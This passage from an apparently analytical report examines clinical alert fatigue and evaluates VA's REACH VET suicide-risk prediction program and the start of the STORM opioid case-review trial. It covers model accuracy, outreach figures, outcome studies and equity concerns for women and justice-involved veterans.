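Most evidence on alert fatigue comes from reminders and drug warnings, and researchers rarely define the term. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one review had a working definition, which was based on the number of alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure.

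The most detailed figures come from a passive alert at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) followed 418 physicians through 55,649 visits over 41 months. Physicians who had seen more than 720 alerts of any kind except drug alerts in the previous 90 days had 62% lower odds of responding than those who had seen fewer than 125. If the physicians who had seen fewer alerts responded to 40% of depression alerts, those who had seen more would respond to about 20%.

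Physicians with 125 to 333 recent alerts responded slightly more often than those with fewer, and response rates fell only above that range. Stable differences between physicians do not explain the result, because it hardly changed when the researchers compared each physician with themselves at other times. However, the researchers did not adjust for calendar date, so something else that changed over the same months could have contributed.

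Physicians responded to between 50% and 60% of the depression alerts until June 2019, when the average number of other alerts at the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses then fell gradually over many months, so a hospital that compared the month before the change with the month after would probably have concluded that the extra alerts had not reduced responses.

Repetition, as well as volume, affects whether clinicians accept reminders. In the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the reminders a typical clinician received were repeats about the same patient within a year. Clinicians became 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five percentage points that this share rose. They overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder about a patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

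Only 35 of the 596 flagged visits in the Vanderbilt trial were by patients already in the trial. Repeat flags would be more common in permanent use. The model relies on diagnoses, medications and five years of past visits, which change slowly, so a patient it flags in March will often still be above the threshold in September. A neurologist who asked about suicide in March and heard a clear "no" may see little reason to ask again.

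Response to alerts can fall over time even when their number does not increase. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), 178 physicians received prompts to refer patients to a research study, and their response rate declined steadily over 36 weeks, from roughly 50% to 35% according to Ancker and colleagues. Their own study found no such decline for newly introduced reminders, so a decline is worth checking for but not certain.

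Clinicians keep accepting some alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning that a patient's genes may affect how the body handles common painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024. The software issued only 2,361 in that time, each about a specific drug and a known genetic result. But clinicians accepted just 40% of alerts about patients who had taken such a drug before, compared with 96% of the rest. They seem to have paid less attention when the warning conflicted with a patient's apparently safe experience.

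### A gain now and a possible loss later

Every interruption takes attention from something else. Suppose clinicians in a department see 1,000 other pop-up alerts a month and respond to 30% of them, or 300. The department adds 50 suicide-risk alerts, and clinicians respond to 42% of these, or 21. If the extra interruptions lower the response rate for the other alerts to 28%, the department loses 20 responses. Whether it is better off depends on what those 20 alerts were about. The Vanderbilt trial could not detect such a loss because it reported responses only to the suicide alert.

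Vanderbilt's alert produced about four pop-ups per clinician in six months, so it probably added little to anyone's burden. The greater danger is that many departments each add an alert that seems harmless alone. The interviews in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* suggest why this happens. The people who govern alerts worried more about an alert failing to appear than about having too many, while clinicians described losing trust and overriding most pop-ups, whether or not they were appropriate.

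Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by removing those that have little effect. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of surveyed physicians said they dismissed alerts without reading them. When the researchers removed two types of minor alert, which together appeared about 13,000 times a month, prescribing did not change significantly. Timing also matters. Some of the Australian junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Vanderbilt's alert appears at the start of a visit, when a neurologist is probably thinking about the patient's tremor or memory.

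A suicide-risk alert also gives clinicians little evidence that responding is worthwhile. At eight pop-ups a year, with one in 225 followed by a suicide attempt within a month, a neurologist would wait an average of 28 years for a true case, and might never hear of the attempt. Meanwhile, patients tell her that they have no suicidal thoughts. After enough of these answers she may stop asking, even if the model is working as its developers intended.

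### What an overseer should log

A monthly average response rate can hide a decline when staff change. Suppose clinicians respond to 40% of their early alerts but only 20% after a year. If newcomers have replaced half the staff by then, and everyone receives the same number of alerts, the average is 30%, even though the rate among those who stayed has fallen to 20%. Of Vanderbilt's 71 clinicians, 26 were residents, who leave when their training ends. An overseer therefore needs a record of every alert, including those that nobody answered.

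| What to log for each alert | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Number of alerts of all kinds the clinician saw in the previous 90 days | Shows whether response falls as the total burden grows |
| Time from display to response | Very fast dismissals may mean that clinicians no longer read the alert |
| Position in the clinician's own series, such as 1st or 50th | Separates experienced users from newcomers |
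| Number of earlier alerts about the same patient | Separates the effect of repetition from a general decline |
| The choice made, and whether the notes contain an assessment | Distinguishes clicking from acting |

The overseer should compare each clinician's later responses with their earlier ones, because clinicians who reach their 50th alert sooner see more high-risk patients and may always have responded differently.

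Comparing override rates across types of alert helps to identify why clinicians override them. Ray and colleagues argue that similarly high rates for every type would suggest alert fatigue. If clinicians override only one type, they may have misjudged it, or it may be badly designed, and reducing the total number of alerts may not help.

Vanderbilt's trial produced 289 pop-up alerts in total, too few to reliably detect a decline from 42% to 32%. To distinguish that decline from chance, an overseer would need roughly 360 early alerts and 360 later ones, and more if clinicians differ widely in their habits.

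Logs alone cannot rule out other causes of a decline, such as changes in staffing or patients. Randomizing each visit, as Vanderbilt did, does not solve this problem. Clinicians in the trial saw pop-ups at only half of their flagged visits, half as many as they would see in a full rollout. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that such trials give biased results when earlier alerts change how people respond to later ones. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice it reviewed dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use.

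They propose randomizing clinicians instead. Some would always get the alert, some never would, and others would start or stop at staggered dates. In any given month, the hospital could compare clinicians who had just started getting alerts with those who had received them from the beginning. Both groups would face the same season and staffing, so a lower response among the long-term users would suggest an effect of repeated alerts. The hospital could also check whether clinicians whose alerts had just stopped still asked about suicide without a prompt, or asked less than colleagues who had never had one.

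The drawback of this design is that it needs many clinicians. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of alert fatigue, it estimated the overall benefit more accurately than randomizing each decision did, but only when fatigue was strong and the trial had more than about 5,800 clinicians. A smaller trial could still estimate the effect of repeated alerts, though with a wide margin of error. Three clinics with 71 clinicians would be far too few for a precise estimate, so several health systems would probably have to run the trial together.

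## The Veterans Affairs suicide outreach program, REACH VET

VA has far more patients than Vanderbilt's neurology clinics, which had too few to show whether a suicide model prevents attempts or deaths. Since early 2017, VA's Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment (REACH VET) program has scored about six million people a month and asked clinicians to contact the 0.1% with the highest scores. Staff now try to reach almost all of these veterans, and one large evaluation found fewer documented suicide attempts among them. Two evaluations found no fall in suicides, but both were too small to detect a modest one.

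### From the monthly list to a phone call

The software scores everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years. It then lists the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each of about 140 facilities. The June 2021 lists had 16 to 46 names at the seven facilities examined in *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Because each facility has its own list, a score that puts a veteran on the list in one city might not in another.

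A coordinator at the facility opens the list on a dashboard, decides which clinician is best placed to help each veteran, and notifies that clinician, who may work in mental health or primary care. The clinician reviews the veteran's record, considers whether the treatment should change, and contacts the veteran. The change might be a new safety plan, more frequent contact, or help getting to appointments. VA recommends such steps but does not require any particular one. The coordinator and the clinician record their actions in the veteran's file, and VA calculates its performance figures from those notes.

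The outreach call has no script. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), Matthew Miller, VA's executive director of suicide prevention, describes a typical one. The caller tells the veteran "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide", offers resources, and asks what would help.

Besides using REACH VET, VA screens patients with questions about suicidal thoughts, and clinicians can put a high-risk flag on a patient's record. But McCarthy, a VA researcher who helped build and evaluate the program, reports in the talk *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative on a standard question about suicidal thoughts. GAO compared the model's lists with the high-risk flags from February 2017 to June 2021 and found that the model identified veterans whom other methods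 had not.

### The 61-variable model

Researchers at VA and the National Institute of Mental Health started work on the model in 2013. Their first version was a logistic regression with 381 inputs. They built it on records from 2009 to 2011, using every patient who died by suicide in a given month and a 1% sample of those who survived the month. When they tested it, the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores died by suicide at about 30 times the rate of VA patients overall.

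A model with 381 inputs is slow to compute, and many of the inputs overlap. It can also pick up chance patterns that do not recur in new patients. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped refine the model, told Government Executive that accuracy rises as variables are added, then levels off, and eventually falls.

To find the best number of variables, the researchers divided the data into ten parts. They fitted models of increasing size to nine parts and checked their accuracy on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been held out once. They then chose the variables with a penalized regression, as in version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, and dropped those whose weights shrank to zero. The 61 remaining variables included past suicide attempts, diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder, certain medications, and recent emergency visits.

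VA set the model's coefficients, the weight given to each input, in 2017 and scored veterans with the same ones until version 2.0 replaced the model in June 2025.

### What a list of 6,276 names can catch

Harris and colleagues applied the 2017 coefficients to VA's records for five months of 2018 and checked which patients attempted suicide or died by it in the following 30 days. These are the monthly averages:

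| | Suicide | Suicide or attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored | 6,277,109 | 6,277,109 |
| Patients flagged | 6,276 | 6,276 |
| Events among all patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Events among flagged patients | 3.4 | 325 |
| PPV | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Share of events missed | 98.1% | 85.5% |
| Highest possible PPV for a list this long | about 2.8% | about 36% |

The last row shows how much of the low PPV is due to the rarity of suicide. The list has 6,276 places, but only about 179 patients die by suicide in a month. Even a perfect model, which put all 179 on the list, would have a PPV of 179 ÷ 6,276, or just over 2.8%, because the other 6,097 places would go to patients who did not die by suicide that month. No model with a list of that length could meet an overseer's demand for a PPV of 10% for suicide within a month.

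The rarity of suicide does not explain the missed cases, though. The list was long enough to include every patient who would die by suicide that month, but it included fewer than 2% of them. The model still did much better than chance. A list of 6,276 patients picked at random would include someone who died by suicide about once every five or six months, while the model's list included three or four such patients every month.

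The model was much better at finding people who attempt suicide than people who die by it, although its developers had trained it only on deaths. It flagged 14.5% of the patients who attempted suicide or died by it, and about one in 19 flagged veterans had one of these outcomes within 30 days. Past attempts are among the inputs, and people who have made one attempt often make another. A program that relies on these flags therefore has a better chance of reducing attempts than of reducing deaths.

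The outreach was already under way in 2018, so it may have prevented some deaths among flagged patients and made the model look less accurate than it was. Harris and colleagues think this effect was minimal. Even if the outreach had halved suicides among flagged patients, without it the model would have flagged only about 7 of the 182 patients who died by suicide each month, missing 96%. The researchers also had to reconstruct the scores because VA's original 2018 scores were not available. They appear to have ranked all patients together instead of facility by facility, so the actual lists probably differed somewhat from theirs.

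Based on these figures, the program can prevent only a small share of VA's suicides. If the outreach had prevented every suicide among flagged patients within the month, VA would have had about 176 suicides instead of 179. According to GAO, VA acknowledged in its 2018 strategy that outreach to individuals at high risk cannot significantly reduce the overall veteran suicide rate.

Local staff also can't tell from outcomes whether the list is any good. At a PPV of 0.054%, a facility with 46 names a month would expect a flagged veteran to die by suicide within 30 days of a list about once every three years. A facility with 16 names a month would expect one such death in almost ten years.

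### Nearly complete outreach

VA can measure what its staff do much more easily than what happens to patients. McCarthy gives these figures for the flagged veterans:

| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the case | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the case | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
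| Staff tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Share of those attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

The last row understates the improvement because its percentages leave out veterans whom nobody tried to contact. In March 2017, staff reached 2,024 of the 6,334 veterans on the list, or 32%. In December 2018, they reached 4,020 of 6,624, or 61%. An overseer who tracked only the success rate among veterans staff tried to contact would have seen a small decline in 2018, even though the number reached had nearly doubled. Staff may by then have been trying veterans who were harder to reach. In September 2021, they reached about 88% of the veterans on the list.

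VA achieved this with a written mandate, a coordinator at each facility, and monthly performance reports to regional managers. Few of the programs described so far can show such complete follow-up. But the figures come from notes in which staff record that they did the task, so they don't measure whether a review was careful or a conversation useful.

The program's first outcome evaluation, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), looked at flagged veterans who had gone two years without a new safety plan. Within six months of joining the list, 16.8% had a new plan, compared with 12.8% of similar veterans before the program began. The program probably helped, but five in six still had no new plan. Some may not have needed one, though all were among the patients VA considered most at risk.

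Many names stay on the list from month to month. In the evaluation, 40,816 people joined the list over 22 months, and each month's list had roughly 6,500 names, so fewer than a third of the names on an average list were new. Clinicians may decide that a veteran they have already contacted does not need another call, so a monthly count of calls is a poor guide to how many people the program has helped.

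### Fewer documented attempts in the 2021 evaluation

Comparing each veteran's suicide attempts before and after they joined the list would make almost any program look effective. A recent attempt raises a veteran's risk score, so many join the list soon after an especially bad period, and most of them would have fewer attempts in the next six months even without a call. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

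McCarthy and colleagues ran the model on records from March 2014 to December 2015, before the program existed, to find the patients it would have flagged. They compared these patients with those flagged between March 2017 and December 2018. Because suicide attempts might have become more or less common among all high-risk patients between the two periods, the researchers also included patients from each period who scored just below the threshold, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. The four groups totaled 173,313 people.

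The table shows how the share of patients with a documented attempt changed from the six months before flagging to the six months after, in percentage points:

| | Top 0.1% | Just below the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program, 2014–2015 | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| With the program, 2017–2018 | −10 | −4 | −6 |

Attempts fell by seven points among similar patients who got no outreach, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the program's effect by attributing the whole ten-point drop to it. The researchers instead used triple differences, a method named for its three subtractions. In each period, they subtracted the "before" figure from the "after" figure for each group, then subtracted the change among patients just below the threshold from the change in the top group. Finally, they subtracted the earlier period's result (−4) from the later period's (−6),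 which gave −2.

After adjustment for age and sex, the estimated reduction grew from two percentage points to five, with a 95% confidence interval of three to six. VA reports this as a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented attempt, but the figure is a difference between proportions. It therefore means a drop of five percentage points, which is much larger than a 5% cut in the existing rate. Adjusting only for age and sex would not normally more than double an estimate, so the size of the effect is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

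The method also assumes that, without the program, the gap between the two risk groups would have changed in the same way in both periods. McCarthy and colleagues checked this against earlier data and found differences in trend that were statistically significant but close to zero for most outcomes, including suicide attempts.

Documented attempts are also limited to those that VA staff learned about and recorded. Staff in closer touch with a veteran may hear of attempts they would otherwise have missed, so the true reduction may be larger than the estimate. But recording can change for other reasons. According to McCarthy, reports from VA facilities identify only about one in three suicides among veterans in VA care. If facilities record attempts as incompletely, a change in reporting habits could look like a change in behavior.

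The evaluation also found that flagged veterans completed slightly more outpatient appointments, about one extra for every three people, and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Their total number of outpatient mental health visits did not change significantly.

The results for deaths were less encouraging. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans died by suicide (0.28%), compared with 92 of 36,602 similar veterans before the program (0.25%). After the researchers accounted for patients just below the threshold, they found no significant effect on suicide or on deaths from any cause. They calculated that they would need at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% fall in suicides over six months, but had about 150,000. The National Institute of Mental Health, which had helped to develop the model, announced the results under the headline *Study Shows REACH VET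 Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk*. The headline fairly describes the findings on attempts and appointments, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the program had reduced suicides.

### No detectable fall in deaths in the 2025 follow-up

Some of the same researchers studied the question again with more patients and up to two years of follow-up. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) used 266,246 observations and included veterans flagged up to June 2021. It took causes of death from national death certificates, which record a death even if no VA clinician heard about it.

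This study used difference-in-differences, comparing patients above and below the threshold both before the program and while it was running. It could not measure the change within each patient because a patient can't die both before and after joining the list. Before the program, patients in the top 0.1% died by suicide over 24 months at 1.58 times the rate of those just below the threshold (a hazard ratio of 1.58). With the program running, the ratio was 1.46, an estimated 8% reduction (1.46 / 1.58 = 0.92).

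| Follow-up | Observations | Suicides | Hazard ratio for suicide (95% interval) | Hazard ratio for death from any cause (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 266,246 | 566 | 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.15) |
| 12 months | 247,481 | 841 | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) | 1.04 (0.95 to 1.13) |
| 24 months | 178,048 | 904 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) | 1.03 (0.95 to 1.12) |

All six intervals include 1, the value for no effect. The 24-month interval for suicide includes both a 32% reduction and a 24% increase. Chance could easily produce the higher ratios at 6 and 12 months, so they are not good evidence of harm. The result for deaths from any cause is more precise, but it is weak evidence about suicide because only 904 of the 13,686 deaths over 24 months were suicides. Even a program that halved suicides would reduce all deaths by only about 3%.

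The outreach may reduce suicide attempts but not deaths because it mainly helps people whose attempts were unlikely to be fatal. Dent and colleagues point out that people who die by suicide tend to be older than those who survive an attempt, are more often male, have more physical illness and use more lethal methods. Alternatively, the program may prevent some deaths but too few to show up in the study, or the fall in attempts may partly reflect how staff recorded them. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

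The 24-month results may also understate the program's current effect. The researchers had death records only through 2021, so veterans followed for the full 24 months must have been flagged by the end of 2019. Many were flagged when staff were contacting far fewer than 99% of flagged patients. VA could check this by comparing veterans flagged in 2017 with those flagged in 2021. If outreach prevents suicides, the later group should show a larger benefit.

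### Why the study would need 1.4 million patients

Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference in suicide risk over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients. The number is so large because few patients die by suicide, about 0.34% within a year in their study. At that rate, 100,000 patients without the program would have about 340 suicides. If the program prevents one in ten, 100,000 patients with it would have 306. Chance alone would typically shift this difference of 34 deaths by about 25 in either direction, so a real benefit of this size would often be indistinguishable from chance.

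With 700,000 patients in each group (1.4 million in total), the expected difference is 238 deaths and the typical chance variation is only about 67, so a benefit would be hard to miss. Adding patients helps because the expected difference grows in proportion to the number of patients, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

The actual comparison is harder than this example because chance affects four groups. Judging by the width of its intervals, the 2025 study could reliably detect only a fall in suicides of about a third. Detecting a 10% fall with the same design would probably take even more than 1.4 million patients. Waiting will not give VA a large enough sample. A VA official told Congress in 2025 that the program had identified over 130,000 veterans since 2017. At that pace, it would need more than 40 years to flag 700,000.

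An overseer should therefore not expect VA to prove that the program modestly reduces suicides, or treat the lack of proof as evidence that it fails. A 10% reduction would still be worthwhile for a program that consists largely of chart reviews and phone calls. VA could get an answer sooner by measuring outcomes that are more common than suicide, such as hospital treatment for self-harm. This evidence would be most convincing if VA identified those outcomes in the same way for every patient, whether or not a coordinator was following them.

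### Women veterans

In 2024 The Fuller Project, a news organization that reports on women, revealed that the model gave more weight to being a white man than to factors that mainly affect women. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, a Military.com article, summarizes the findings. The model raised the scores of veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but had no similar term for any group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women veterans tell their VA clinician that they have experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men.

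The report came soon after data showed that the suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% from 2020 to 2021, nearly four times the increase among men. Paulette Yazzie, an Air Force veteran, called it "offensive that VA could rationalize overlooking women veterans at risk of suicide."

These are two separate complaints, and the one about omitted risk factors is stronger. Men die by suicide more often than women, so a model built to find the patients most likely to die will give weight to being male if that improves its predictions. Some people will still object, because a woman in serious danger may lose her place on the list to a man in slightly more danger. VA could avoid this by reserving places for women, but unless it made the list longer, it would have to drop some men with higher estimated risk.

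Leaving out a risk factor is a different problem, because it makes the estimates themselves wrong. Suppose a model gives 900 women the same risk of 2 in 100,000, but 300 of them have experienced sexual trauma and actually have a risk of 4 in 100,000, while the other 600 have a risk of 1 in 100,000. The average is still 2 in 100,000, so checking calibration among women as a whole would not reveal the error. But the model ranks the 300 women at highest risk too low. It would also rank men who had experienced such trauma too low.

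It is unclear how much this affected the lists. McCarthy and colleagues reported that women made up 7.0% of the veterans who joined the list in 2017 and 2018, and 7.5% of those just below the threshold. These figures do not show whether the model overlooked women more often than men. To show that, VA would have to publish the model's sensitivity for suicide attempts separately for women and men. Harris and colleagues did not report their results by sex. Suicides alone are too few for a reliable comparison, since the model catches only three or four a month among women and men combined.

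### Veterans in the legal system

Researchers have also tested whether omitting a risk factor matters for veterans who have been in contact with courts, jails or prisons, a group with one of the highest suicide rates among VA patients. The 61-variable model has no input for legal involvement, yet it flagged many of these veterans. They made up 0.8% of patients in 2018 but 11.8% of the flagged group, according to Harris and colleagues, probably because risk factors it does include, such as past suicide attempts, are common among them.

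The model was somewhat more sensitive for these veterans than for VA patients overall. It missed 82% of their suicides, though that figure is very imprecise because there were only three or four a month. It missed 72% of suicides and attempts combined. Of the veterans it flagged in this group, 6.8% died by suicide or attempted it within 30 days.

In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) tried to improve on this using records from 2021. They refitted the model to predict suicide attempts as well as deaths, first on all VA patients and then only on those with legal involvement. They also tried adding four risk factors that clinicians had suggested: family discord, severe pain, a positive answer on a suicide questionnaire, and a past attempt that caused injury.

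| Model, tested on veterans with legal involvement | PPV for suicide or attempt | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted on all VA patients | 11.7% | 55.1% |
| Refitted on veterans with legal involvement | 12.4% | 52.7% |
| The same, with four added risk factors | 12.1% | 53.6% |

A model fitted only to these veterans would identify about five more people a month, a difference that could be due to chance. The added risk factors did not help, and neither did an input marking patients who had legal involvement. The model's existing inputs may have already contained most of the same information.

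All three versions did much better than the original model did in 2018, so refitting the model to predict attempts may have helped most. But the years differed, and the later study identified more kinds of legal involvement. It also tested each model on the records used to fit it, and a model almost always performs better on those than on new patients. VA therefore can't assume that refitting would bring gains this large in practice.

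The study is also relevant to the dispute over women. An important risk factor does not always improve a model's ranking, because other inputs may already reflect it. Military sexual trauma might add more than legal involvement did, particularly if the other inputs reflect it poorly, but VA can find out only by comparing the model's accuracy for women with and without it.

### Version 2.0

VA began using a new model in June 2025. A 2026 paper in *BMJ Mental Health* describes the model's development, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarizes it. The researchers used records from 2016 to 2019 for more than 7 million veterans. The model's 650 predictors, more than ten times as many as in version 1.0, include clinical and demographic details and characteristics of the area where a patient lives. The model uses ensemble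 methods, which combine the predictions of several models.

The new predictors include military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. VA also removed race and ethnicity, so the model can no longer rank a white patient above a Black patient with an otherwise identical record. Other predictors, such as neighborhood characteristics, may still carry some of the same information. Removing race also does not ensure that the model is equally accurate for every group, and it could make risk estimates less accurate for Black or Native American veterans if the remaining predictors work less well for them.

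Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that version 2.0 finds more cases than its predecessor, concentrates more of the risk in the flagged group, and performs equitably across demographic groups, but its summary gives no figures. "Equitable" could mean that the model catches the same share of suicides among women as among men, or that a given score corresponds to the same risk for both. When two groups have different suicide rates, an imperfect model generally can't do both, so an overseer should ask which meaning VA chose and what the results were for each group.

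An overseer should also ask how the model performs on recent patients. Its training data ended more than five years before the launch, and the pandemic came in between. Some veterans in that data had also received outreach because of version 1.0.

No published study has shown whether veterans fare better under version 2.0, since both outcome evaluations cover people flagged by version 1.0. A 24-month study of even the first veterans flagged by the new version could not finish before mid-2027, and death records take further time to arrive. VA's yearly suicide figures can't show the effect of version 2.0 either. The 2026 report shows a falling suicide rate among veterans enrolled in VA care and a rising rate among those who are not, according to FOX 5 DC's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026). But the data in these reports are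 usually about two years old, so this one probably includes no deaths from after the launch. Version 1.0 is also unlikely to explain the difference, since the veterans it flagged accounted for only about 2% of suicides among VA patients.

VA could learn more by offering outreach to a random half of the patients just below the program's risk threshold, about 6,000 people a month, and comparing suicide attempts and hospital admissions between the halves. Clinicians would be reluctant to withhold calls from the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores, but patients just below the threshold do not get outreach under the program now. VA has run this kind of test before, when it randomized part of the rollout of its model for patients who take opioids.

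### Whether the calls are worth making

VA has a reasonable case for the program even if it never shows a fall in suicides. Most people on the list probably need more help than the average patient, and a call can lead to that help whether or not the danger is suicide. A flagged veteran who does not die by suicide that month is a false alarm only if the list is judged solely on predicting suicide deaths. About 5% of flagged veterans attempt suicide or die by it within 30 days. Almost half of those on the list in October 2020 had been homeless in the previous two years. McCarthy and colleagues examined deaths among 30,288 flagged veterans and found that 158 died within six months from external causes other than suicide, such as accidents, nearly twice as many as died by suicide.

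This argument has a weakness, because the model predicts the risk of suicide rather than the risk of death in general. Flagged veterans were less likely to die from any cause within six months than veterans just below the threshold (2.2% compared with 3.2%), who were older on average. To prevent as many deaths of all kinds as possible, VA would need a different list.

Each call takes little staff time. If the chart review, call and notes take an hour per veteran, covering 6,600 veterans a month would take about 40 full-time staff nationwide. But the work is not spread evenly. Suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying veterans who did not respond. Repeated calls to veterans on the list leave less time for patients who have just told a nurse they are thinking of killing themselves.

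Kessler makes this objection most directly, although he helped build the model. He argues that VA should start with patients recently discharged from the hospital and apply a different model to them. He says that, for the same money and effort, this would reach three times as many of the people who go on to die by suicide. The claim rests on research that was still in progress in 2025. If he is right, the list would include about 10 of each month's 179 suicides instead of 3.4, but would still miss about 94% of them. Reaching more of these people would save lives only if the outreach works, and the studies of deaths have not shown that it does.

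VA could instead make the list longer. In its original research, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 24% of suicides. At VA's current size, contacting that share of patients would mean contacting about 314,000 people to reach about 43 of those who die by suicide in a month. That is 7,300 people for each suicide, compared with about 1,850 on the present list. Each contact would have to cost much less, perhaps a text message or a short check-in at the next appointment, and nobody has tested whether those would help.

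No version of the list can include veterans who don't use VA care. Almost half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had received neither health care nor benefits from VA, according to figures cited by Government Executive.

The claim that false alarms do little harm also depends on how veterans feel about the calls, and there is little evidence about that. David Shulkin, who ran VA when the program began, recalls hearing from staff that veterans asked, "How did you know that this was the worst time of my life?" Staff are more likely to share stories like that with the head of the department than to share complaints. Shulkin also told Government Executive that later research showed the program was saving lives, but neither evaluation found that it was.

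Reger and colleagues (2021) found that veterans on a psychiatric ward generally considered the idea acceptable. But these veterans were already in treatment, and the program had not necessarily contacted them. A veteran who gets an unexpected call may react differently, and may even tell his doctor less at the next visit. VA records whether staff reached each veteran, so it could easily ask a sample of those reached a few weeks later whether the call helped and whether they would want another.

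## The Veterans Affairs opioid case-review trial, STORM

VA's suicide outreach program had no randomized comparison group, so researchers compared flagged veterans with patients from earlier years. VA tested its case-review program for patients who take opioids more rigorously, by randomizing the dates on which medical centers had to extend it to more patients. The program relies on the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), a risk model with a dashboard for clinicians. The trial found no change in overdoses, falls or the other events the program was meant to reduce. After statistical adjustment, the odds of death were 22% lower with the program, but this evidence is weaker than the randomized design would suggest.

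### From the score to the case review

STORM covers VA patients with an active opioid prescription and those treated for opioid use disorder (addiction to opioids) in the past year. It estimates each patient's chance of an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. Its inputs include past overdoses, opioid dose, mental health diagnoses and emergency visits.

According to AHRQ PSNet's *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022), the software updates its data every night. The dashboard shows the patient's estimated risk, the factors behind it, upcoming appointments and the other clinicians involved. It also suggests safety measures, such as a suicide safety plan or naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

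The developers estimated that the 100,000 patients with the highest scores, 8.8% of the total, would include 50.2% of those who went on to have an overdose or suicide event. The PPV would be about 12%, so staff would review about eight patients for each one who has an event. This PPV assumes that the 7.9% error rate reported by AHRQ PSNet is the share of patients without an event whom the model would flag, which it almost certainly is. AHRQ PSNet writes that the model would incorrectly identify "only 7.9% of that risk cohort", but that would mean a PPV of 92%, which is impossible for a model that gives 99% of patients a risk below 17%.

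In 2017 every VA facility had the dashboard but no policy required anyone to use it, according to slides from PEPReC, the VA center that evaluated the program. In March 2018 VA ordered its medical centers to review every patient in the "very high" category, which then meant an estimated risk above 16.56%, or about the top 1% of patients nationally. The review team must include a facility lead and someone from addiction treatment or mental health, and can add pain specialists or pharmacists. The team reviews the patient's risk, prescriptions and safety measures, then changes the treatment or sends recommendations to the patient's own clinicians.

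### How the trial worked

Strombotne, Legler and colleagues (2022) report the main results in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*. All 140 VA medical centers entered the trial on April 18, 2018, when they had to review only the 1% of patients with the highest estimated risk. The researchers randomly divided the centers into two groups of 70. From February 12, 2019, the first group had to review every patient with an estimated risk above 6.09%, about the top 5%. The second group had to do the same from August 13.

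| Patients whom centers had to review | April 2018 to February 2019 | February to August 2019 | From August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 70 centers | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 5% |
| Other 70 centers | Top 1% | Top 1% | Top 5% |

The trial studied the 44,042 patients whose risk lay between the two thresholds. Of these, 32,197 entered the study before the mandate applied to patients like them at their center, and 11,845 entered afterward. The researchers followed each patient for up to 127 days and ended follow-up in March 2020, when the pandemic began to change how veterans used health care. Patients in the top 1% were subject to review throughout, so the trial can't show whether reviews help the people at highest risk.

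### No change in adverse events, and a lower adjusted death rate

The primary outcome covered nine kinds of serious adverse event, including overdoses, falls, other accidents and suicide-related events. The table gives the main results, with odds ratios in the last column. The odds are the number of patients with an outcome divided by the number without it. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the program.

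| Within 127 days | Before the mandate applied | Under the mandate | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) |
| Accidental fall | 6.9% | 7.3% | 1.09 (0.92 to 1.30) |
| Opioid overdose | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.18 (0.81 to 1.73) |
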